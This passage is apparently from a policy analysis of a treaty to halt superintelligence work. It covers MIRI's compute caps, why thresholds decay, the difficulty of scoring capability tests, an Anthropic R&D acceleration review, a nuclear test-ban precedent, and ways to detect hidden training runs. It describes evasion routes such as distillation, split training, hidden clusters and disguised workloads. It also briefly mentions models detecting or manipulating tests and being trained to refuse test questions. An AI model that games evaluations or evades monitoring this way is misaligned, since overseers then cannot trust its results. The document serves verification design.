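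### MIRI's proposed agreement

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI goes much further than these laws. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers could make it safe, which might take decades. The two countries would be the first, and perhaps only, members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus. The council would choose a Director-General to lead a Coalition Technical Body, which would do the daily work.

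The limits on training compute are as follows:

- Above 10^24 operations, training is forbidden.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must submit its code, data and compute estimate in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, which may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can pause it.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train a model without permission.
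- Models that existed before the agreement may receive no more than 10^23 operations of further training.

Llama 3.1-405B used 38 times the permitted maximum of 10^24 FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3 used about three times the maximum. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit. Many were public and nobody could recall them, so the last rule limits how much people can modify them. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above the limit.

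Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 low-precision operations a second, so they would take a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A secret cluster of 16 H100s could therefore evade the approval rule fairly easily, but not the ban. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

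The agreement would restrict research that makes general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips and how to manufacture them. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal if it did not advance general ability. Officials would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, probably hundreds of whom are critical to frontier models.

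The technical body would test models from the monitored range to learn what a given amount of compute can now produce, then propose new limits. In an emergency, the Director-General could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Scher and colleagues see the consensus rule as protection against pressure to loosen the agreement, but the rule also makes the agreement hard to tighten. If either the United States or China blocked an emergency reduction, the higher limit would return.

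Countries could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on AI facilities, including in countries that had never signed. A member could leave on 12 months' notice but would have to give up its large chip clusters or disable them permanently.

Scher and colleagues admit many drawbacks. The world would go without some beneficial AI, the United States would lose its lead, and industry and financial markets would bear costs. Inspections could leak sensitive information. Governments could abuse their powers to monitor chips and researchers, although Scher and colleagues think an unrestricted race is more likely to lead to authoritarian rule. They describe their numbers as guesses. They chose to let existing chips keep running, which preserves today's AI services but would let a country that broke the agreement move quickly.

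Scher and colleagues also published the proposal in July 2026, in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) conference. According to the abstract, the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they lack the political will, and advances in AI could weaken it. MIRI's *Summary* suggests reaching the agreement in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits.

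### How the limit decays

Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for numerical limits. A 150-kiloton explosion is as powerful today as it was in 1974, but the same amount of training compute produces a more capable model each year because developers keep improving their algorithms and data.

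If training efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, an ability that takes C operations to train now will take C / g^t after t years. Scher and colleagues assume that g is 3, so what takes 10^25 operations now would take 10^25 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^23, after three years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes a similar, older estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months.

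The best current estimate is much higher, at about 10× a year including the later stages of training. It comes from Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), which gives an 80% chance that the gain is between 2× and 50×. The last column of the table below shows how long it would be before 16 H100s could produce, with a year of computing, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today, if they could run such a job efficiently.

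| Efficiency gain per year | Compute for a 10^25 ability after three years | Years until 16 H100s suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.3 × 10^24 | 7.6 |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.8 |
| 10× | 10^22 | 2.3 |
| 50× | 8 × 10^19 | 1.4 |

If the computing power needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, a capability that now requires ten times the computing power at which MIRI's ban begins would, in three years, require little enough to need no approval under MIRI's proposal. The proposal is already a year old, so at that rate 10^24 operations can now achieve what took 10^25 when it was published.

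Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found a median of around 10× with one method, but individual results ranged from 2× to 400× and the paper treats the method as unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far, and its 60× estimate depends on subjective weights for those levels.

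A treaty might slow the decay. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help large training runs much more than small ones. If so, developers became more efficient partly because their compute budgets grew, and a cap on compute would prevent some of the improvement. But this finding is extrapolated to 10^23 operations from experiments of at most 10^18. Ho also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks the reason is probably better data, which developers could keep improving under a cap.

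Another figure from Epoch AI is easy to confuse with these. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. This is the price of using a model, which also falls when chips get cheaper or companies cut their margins. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a fall of 5× to 10× a year and attributed only about 3× to better algorithms. The price of use can even fall because training compute has risen, since a developer can train a small model for much longer than usual to match a larger one that costs more to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that a 10-fold saving in use by this method takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Negotiators who lowered a training threshold 13-fold a year would therefore be using the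 wrong number, even though it is close to Ho's.

### Abilities that training compute misses

A trained model can do better if it reasons for longer, or tries a problem many times and keeps the best answer. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately but might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length. The second model would be below every threshold in the laws above, and Ansari finds that existing thresholds place no obligations on inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model. Epoch AI found that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models brought as big an improvement as the Transformer, the design behind most language models.

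Inference is hard to limit because each use takes so little compute. Running a model takes about 2 × N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, so a 100,000-token answer from a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B takes about 8 × 10^16 operations. The compute used to train Llama 3.1-405B would be enough for nearly 500 million such answers. But *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper, points out that if reasoning becomes dangerous only with a great deal of compute, it may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

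Distillation trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, so a threshold that counts only the smaller model's training would miss most of the computation behind it. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance for 3% of its training compute. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, dealt with this gap by also covering models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. MIRI's limit on further training would apparently not apply to a new model trained on an old one's answers. Developers could train such a model with up to 10^24 operations, though inspectors would have to approve the method.

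Developers can also split training across several sites. Rahman concludes that this could let them exceed compute thresholds using clusters that are each too small to require registration.

### What it would cost to keep the limit effective

The simplest remedy is to keep lowering the threshold. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls 10× a year, MIRI's ban would have to drop from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP within two years to keep the same abilities out of reach. The ban would then cover a week's work on 16 H100s, which MIRI compares to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Regulators would also have to guess how fast to lower the threshold. Ho's range implies that next year's should be between 2 × 10^22 and 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Regulators could narrow this range by testing new models before setting the threshold, as MIRI proposes, but some of those models would already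 exist by the time they were tested.

A lower threshold would do little good if people could exceed it using unmonitored chips, so the chip limit would have to fall too. If it fell 10× a year, a limit of 16 H100s would become 1.6 after one year and 0.16 after two. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so by then the limit would cover some home computers. At 3× a year, this would take about four years. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

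Restrictions on research would slow the decay itself, and Barnett thinks they would be necessary for any halt lasting more than a few months. They would also burden people with no interest in superintelligence. A method that trains a general-purpose model with a tenth of the compute also saves hospitals and small companies electricity and money, and the ban on designing better AI chips would hold back a whole industry. Inspectors would have to judge ideas, which are much easier to hide than chips. Scher and colleagues cite American controls on encryption as a precedent, but courts and later governments undid them. Barnett adds that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI could do the research.

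None of these measures deals with long reasoning by a model that already exists. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor or control inference and found that commercial providers already use the basic technology for 15 of them, but none was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, which is the case that matters most for a treaty. Monitoring individual queries would also intrude on users' privacy more than monitoring training runs does.

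### Why compute may still be the best thing to control

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), which proposes a way to train models without large data centres, summarises the usual case for controlling computing power: outsiders can detect it, suppliers can withhold it, regulators can count it, and its supply chain is concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to make those chips.

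Using compute as the measure also lets governments act before a model is trained, when action is easiest. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. Before training, a government has to watch a small number of very large projects, but afterwards it may have to watch everyone with a copy of the model and a small cluster.

The critics mostly object to relying on compute alone. Ansari considers thresholds a useful first screen for models that may be highly capable, but not enough to govern how people use them. Relying on compute is a modest problem for the laws in Europe and California, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only faces extra testing and paperwork, whereas MIRI's ban would stop the project.

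Mueller takes the most sceptical position, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) as calling AI compute "just distributed computing". In Mueller's view, governing it would require total control of the world's distributed computing, which is unrealistic at best. The same paper warns that if training keeps spreading across more sites, frontier runs could become hard to detect within a decade. Ho's estimate of efficiency gains suggests that a fixed threshold could become ineffective in two or three years.

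For the near term, compute still seems the best basis for a rule that has to apply before a model exists, because the alternatives depend on predicting abilities or policing ideas. Compute will be a useful measure only for a short time, which is a reason to start tracking chips early. Barnett recommends recording where chips are and keeping their production concentrated now, even if governments never order a halt. Governments would need much the same system to slow AI development or to require particular safety methods.

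## Testing what a model can do

A compute limit depends on guessing how capable a model a given amount of training will produce. A treaty could avoid the guess by testing the finished model. Its members might agree, for example, that a developer whose model scores above 80% on certain tests must notify other governments or stop training stronger models. To apply such a rule, members would have to choose the tasks, run the model on them, score its answers, and decide who may see the result.

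### Choosing the tasks

A useful test has to be too hard for today's models, but it may not stay hard for long. FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark, or standard set of test problems, run by Epoch AI. The best model scored about 5% on its hardest tier when that tier came out in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. If a treaty had set a threshold anywhere between those scores, a model would have crossed it within 14 months. Crossing it would also have shown little about whether the model was dangerous, since the problems test only mathematics.

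Negotiators could choose test tasks closer to the dangers they fear. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that tied stricter safeguards to preset levels of ability. When Anthropic (2026) revised the policy in February, it reported that these levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models came to pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company concluded that because it was uncertain itself, it could make only a weak case for other companies and governments to act.

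The choice of tasks also affects how a model compares with people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. People did worst on mathematical and algorithmic tasks (76% correct) and best on vision (84%), while models did best on the mathematical and algorithmic tasks (98%) and worst on vision (83%). The people and the models answered different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. The Sanders-Casar definition covers AI that matches human performance over a broad range of tasks, so the results of a test based on it would depend on how many of the questions had pictures.

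### Running and scoring the model

A model's score depends on how long it may reason and what tools it has, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Kelly and colleagues allowed no tools but varied the amount of reasoning. On their strictest measure, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no reasoning and 44.7% at a high setting. A developer trying to stay below a treaty's capability limit would want the test to allow little reasoning and few tools, while an inspector would want it to allow at least as much as a determined user could pay for. The inspector has the better case, because the treaty is about what the model could do for such a user. But no test budget is obviously large enough, since a government could always spend ten times as much.

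Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as success. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into 136 families, each with four slightly different versions of the same problem, and ran every question several times. The table gives three of their measures, the last two of which are based on 16 attempts per family, four at each version.

| Model | Correct on a single try | At least one of 16 correct | All 16 correct |
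|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100.0% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

A treaty threshold of 90% would cover three of these models on the first measure, all four on the second and only GPT-6.2 Astra on the third. Negotiators also couldn't calculate one measure from another. If Gemini 4 Carbon's errors were independent, it would get all 16 right about 49% of the time (0.956^16). Its actual rate is 80.5% because its errors are concentrated on particular questions.

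The right measure depends on the danger. A hacker who can try 16 times needs only one success, so the middle column is the relevant one. An AI system carrying out a long plan needs to succeed every time if one mistake would expose the plan.

The same choice affects the best-known measure of how much work AI can do alone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by researchers at METR, introduced the 50% time horizon, the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task that takes people time t is

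p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Take a hypothetical model with an h of 16 hours, and suppose its horizon at 80% success is a fifth of that, or 3.2 hours. Then β is about 0.86, and the horizon at 99% success is under five minutes. A ban on AI that can do "two days' work" would mean very little without a success rate.

Tests also need a rule for scoring refusals. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure, which makes sense when the aim is to measure reliability. This lowered Claude Opus 5.5's strictest score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Under a treaty, the same rule would let a developer appear compliant by training its model to refuse the test questions. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect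 and manipulate testing.

A Google model graded the answers to this exam. An Anthropic model then checked the answers marked wrong and flagged about 3% of them as possibly correct. That is a small error, but the United States and China would still have to agree on whose AI does the grading.

### Comparing the score with a line

On the strictest measure, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 79.1%, each with a margin of error of 6.4 percentage points. A legal limit of 80% would ban Gemini 4 Carbon and permit GPT-6.1 Sol, although the exam can't show which is more reliable. The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of question families, so reducing it to one point would take about 41 times as many families, or roughly 5,600.

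Anthropic has had the same trouble with its own threshold for the company's rate of progress. Under the current version of its policy, AI research counts as dangerously automated if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" AI capabilities to progress at double the normal rate, and automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. A ban on recursive self-improvement might need a similar trigger.

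METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the source of the earlier estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before it included Anthropic's latest internal models.

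The threshold is 2, so these figures don't settle whether Anthropic had crossed it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, says she thinks it had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. A treaty would need a rule for such cases. Anthropic would comply if the rule used the central estimate of 1.9, but not if developers had to show that they were below the threshold, because the interval reaches 2.8.

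The wording of the threshold caused trouble as well. Anthropic clarified it in April 2026 because an earlier version could have meant either doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra's rough model suggests how different these are. It assumes that the rate of discovery depends equally on researchers' labour, L, and on the compute available for experiments, K:

rate of discovery ∝ √(L × K).

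If K stays the same, doubling the rate takes four times the labour. Progress also comes from larger training runs, so Cotra thinks algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. That takes four to nine times the labour, and perhaps ten times by now, because the easier ideas have already been found. A company would therefore reach the threshold when AI made its researchers twice as productive on one reading, but might not until they were ten times as productive on the other.

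In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) raises the more basic objection that nobody has a scale on which each extra point means the same increase in AI ability. Suppose an index rises from 100 to 110 in one year and to 130 in the next. AI seems to have improved twice as much in the second year, but if each point above 110 represents half as much ability as a point below it, the improvement was the same in both years.

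Anthropic's policy partly avoids this by giving an example in terms of resources. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve 3× a year, the combined gain is 9× a year. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' gains in one, so the threshold would be 81×. But estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from 2× to 50× (see the previous section). With compute still growing 3× a year, the threshold could be anywhere from 36× to 22,500×.

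### Acting on a forecast

On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's securities filing, which bases this claim on expected future models and the overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, the company had written that it did not think its newest model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing is about where the research is heading rather than about a single model.

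Forecasts have an advantage over observed results because the research behind an acceleration is already finished by the time benchmark scores show it. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed one acceleration only afterwards. A treaty triggered by observed results could take effect too late.

But a rival government can't inspect an expectation the way it can inspect a test result. According to Zinner, the filing doesn't specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Under a treaty, a government could delay its obligations by claiming that its companies expected nothing unusual, and other governments would struggle to disprove this. A forecast therefore works better as a company's voluntary warning than as a trigger for obligations between rivals, unless the parties agree in advance on how to make it and exchange the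 data behind it.

### Who may see the result

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, details of how it used its training compute, and forecasts for a future model. In return, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

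Through this arrangement, the public still learned something that Anthropic alone had not disclosed. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, contrasts this with the private version, in which Anthropic called it plausible that the factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. In May, METR (2026) had also found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about risk, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey.

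Governments would find such access harder to arrange. Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, but still considered most of the best evidence too useful to competitors to publish. A company would have even more reason to hide that evidence from a rival state. The evidence that AI is speeding up research includes details of how the research is done, so an inspector who could check the claim might also learn to copy the methods.

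A neutral organisation could have full access and announce only whether a developer had exceeded the limit. But a government that disliked the verdict would have no way to check it. It might doubt the evaluators' competence or independence, as China might if all the available evaluators were American.

The test has to stay secret too. Kelly and colleagues withhold 432 of their 544 questions so that developers can't train models on them. If inspectors run secret questions on a developer's computers, the developer may be able to record the questions. If the developer hands over the model instead, the inspectors have a copy of the developer's most valuable asset. Some tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons would also be dangerous to share with anyone.

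### The dispute over 150 kilotons

The 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty shows how much trouble measurement can cause even when both sides agree on what they are measuring. The United States estimated the yield of Soviet tests, meaning their energy in thousands of tonnes of TNT, from earthquake detectors outside the Soviet Union. These gave a seismic magnitude, m, which is related to the yield in kilotons, Y, by

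m = a + b log₁₀ Y, or equivalently Y = 10^((m − a)/b).

The constants a and b depend on the rock. Beneath the Nevada test site, hot rock absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves. The older, colder rock beneath the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, transmits them better, so an explosion of the same size produces a larger magnitude. Typical published values are a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for Nevada, and a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for Semipalatinsk. With the Semipalatinsk values, a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons produces a magnitude of about 6.08. Using the Nevada values for that magnitude would give about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit.

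American officials knew about the difference and corrected for it, but they and many seismologists disagreed about the size of the correction. Even small changes matter because the formula is exponential. For an explosion of magnitude 6.1, with b fixed at 0.75, the estimates are as follows:

| Value of a | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|
| 4.45 | 160 |
| 4.35 | 220 |
| 4.25 | 290 |
| 4.05 | 540 |

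From 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet nuclear tests were a "likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit. Seismologists such as Lynn Sykes argued that the tests were consistent with the limit if the correction was large enough. The Central Intelligence Agency lowered its estimates of Soviet yields by about a fifth in 1986. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the limit.

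The negotiators had foreseen the problem. Under the treaty's protocol, each country would reveal the yields of two past tests in each geologically distinct area, so the other could work out the constants. They had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would lead to consultations and not count as violations. The administration argued that it couldn't ratify a treaty it couldn't verify. But the countries would exchange the yields, which would have improved verification, only after ratification, and that didn't happen until 1990.

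In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in September. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and they could work out the yield from how fast its working length shrank, without the seismic formula. Seismologists could then calculate the formula's constant a from the known yield and the measured magnitude. If an explosion of 120 kilotons had a magnitude of 6.01, for example, and b was 0.75, a would be 6.01 − 0.75 × log₁₀ 120, or 4.45. Each country also told the other the yields of five of its earlier tests.

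The experiment supported the larger correction and tested methods that became part of a new protocol in 1990. The treaty entered into force that December. Better relations between the superpowers had made both the experiment and the protocol possible.

### A joint calibration exercise for AI

The United States and China could begin a similar exercise with models that anyone can download, so neither would have to reveal a secret. Each would run its own tests and the other's on the same models, with the same tools, reasoning budget and number of attempts. If the scores differed, their experts could trace the cause, such as a marking rule or a software setting. People in both countries would also take the tests to establish the human standard. Later, each government could let the other's team watch tests of one unpublished model at a developer's own site, as the United States and the Soviet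 Union did with their nuclear explosions.

This would remove some of the disagreements described above, but the results might not carry over to other models. Kelly and colleagues found that a model's failure on one version of a question only weakly predicts failure on another. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version accounted for 78 failed attempts, while the other three together accounted for 11. Two tests that experts consider equivalent could therefore rank the same models differently.

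Nuclear yield is also an amount of energy, which exists however well anyone measures it. The cable and the earthquake detectors both measured that amount, so one could be used to correct the other. A second AI test gives another score on different tasks, and there is no underlying number for deciding which test was wrong. An AI calibration would also need repeating every few months as new models and tools appeared, whereas the rock under Semipalatinsk stayed the same from year to year.

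Small errors could also matter more for AI than they did for nuclear tests. A test of 160 kilotons was hardly more dangerous than one of 150, so the superpowers could tolerate slight breaches. A government that thinks a model just over the limit could escape human control can't tolerate them, and would want the limit set well below the dangerous level. That would cover many more harmless models, which their owners would resist giving up. A test score is easier to accept as a trigger for consultations or closer inspection, because a mistake would then delay the developer and reveal some of its secrets but wouldn't end the project.

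## Detecting a forbidden training run

A developer who secretly exceeds a compute limit won't hand the model over for testing, so inspectors would have to find the training run itself. How hard that is depends first on how big the run is.

### The size of a hidden run

Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100, and training uses 40% of that. A run of 10^25 operations then takes

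10^25 / (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds.

Ninety days is about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds, so finishing the run in that time takes about 3,200 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips draw about 4.5 megawatts (MW).

Nvidia's newer B200 is about 2.25 times as fast. It draws about 2.3 kilowatts, including 60% extra for cooling, based on figures in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026).

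| Operations | H100s for 90 days | Power | B200s for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.45 MW | 140 | 0.3 MW |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 1,400 | 3.3 MW |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW | 14,000 | 33 MW |

With the same allowance for cooling, the H100s would draw 5.2 MW for a run of 10^25, so the newer chip cuts power by just over a third. The H100 columns are still relevant to China, because the H200s it can buy under licence are about as fast as H100s.

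A patient developer needs far fewer chips. Spread over two years, a run of 10^26 takes about 4,000 H100s and 5.5 MW.

### Three studies of verification

Three long studies from 2024 and 2025 set out most of the methods for catching such a run. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues start from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses for nuclear material. Inspectors have to check that declared work is what the developer claims and obeys the rules, and that nobody is doing undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. A cheat will exploit the weakest check, so strong checks elsewhere don't make up for it.

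Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think any one of these layers could verify compliance alone if fully built. But they consider only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months. A 10^25 FLOP training run is at the bottom of that range, and a 10^24 FLOP run is well below it.

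Harack and colleagues assume, pessimistically, that developers can split training among small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve fast, that armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too. In MIRI's survey of verification mechanisms, Scher and Thiergart imagine a government willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. They want verification to make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long as it otherwise would. They also assume that governments want an agreement as urgently as the United States wanted to act after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

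### Satellites and electricity records

Satellites can observe a country without its permission. A large data centre is recognisable in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU*. A facility with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat. It fits in a building of 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on buildings that small. A facility with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

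The researcher Joshua Clymer built an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and none below. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10 MW threshold is based on this analysis alone, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Satellites should therefore detect a 10^26 run that takes 90 days at one site, if the builder doesn't try to hide it. They would probably miss a 10^25 run, or a 10^26 run that takes two years. If the builder does try to hide the run, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The chips could be hidden in an existing factory with a large power supply, so Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter.

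Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall studied how to find clusters of 16 H100s on the US grid, the largest size that MIRI's proposed agreement leaves unregistered. Such a cluster draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 households. A typical business closes at night, so its average load is about half its peak. Among 796 metered buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a load nearly as flat as a training cluster's, so a cluster with its own meter would stand out.

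Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing electricity at up to about 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with what customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

A cluster that shares a meter with a large factory or shop is harder to find. Parshall counts about 235,000 US sites that could hide one, assuming that the host must use at least five times as much power as the cluster. A 10^26 run over two years would need about 130 clusters. If inspectors visit n sites at random, their chance of finding at least one cluster is about

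1 − (1 − 130/235,000)^n,

which reaches 95% after 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year. The US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. A smaller run is harder to catch because it leaves fewer clusters to find. A 10^25 run needs only 13, which raises the number of visits to about 24,000 a year, or 40,000 on Parshall's worst-case assumptions. By the same arithmetic, a run of 10^24, where MIRI's ban begins, would fit in two clusters and take about 90,000 visits a year to catch.

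These figures are based on the assumptions that inspectors recognise every cluster they visit, nobody generates power off the grid, and nobody falsifies the meter readings. The last assumption is reasonable when a government is looking for lawbreakers at home, but much weaker when the government itself is the suspect, because it can control the meters and the utility's records.

### Chip production and sales records

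Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, since many small sites can train one model together. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory, record every change of owner, and check random samples at their declared addresses. Only three companies make the memory these chips need, so inspectors could compare their chip count with a count of the memory.

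Chips that companies sold before anyone was tracking them make a forbidden run harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI on 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them, and attributed 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these last two groups, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. A million chips as fast as an H100 could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in three days. Hiding that many in one place would be very difficult, but a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs only about 3,000 of them.

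A chip's location can also be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI has traced just 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though it looked only for large facilities.

Inspectors could check a chip's location remotely by timing its reply to a message from a server at a known address. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a millisecond is at most 150 km from the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that identifies it, but a government that extracted the key could have another chip reply in its place. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that a version secure against a determined state was at least two years away. Inspectors could instead count chips in person, which needs no new technology.

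### Inspecting declared data centres

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can install cameras and seals to check that the chips stay there, though cameras don't show what the chips are computing. Baker and colleagues also propose checking a building's design for hidden rooms, including during construction, as the IAEA does. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections are possible today if the host lets inspectors in.

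Electrical sensors might be able to detect a forbidden training run. During training, chips repeatedly compute, exchange results and update the model, often about once a second. A model answering customers has no such regular cycle. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single H200. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computation, five seconds at a time. Their software distinguished training from ordinary model use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then disguised the training in four ways. The software detected training under three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even without earlier examples of them, and under the fourth 48% to 88% of the time. An extra rule raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed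 training by 28% to 69%.

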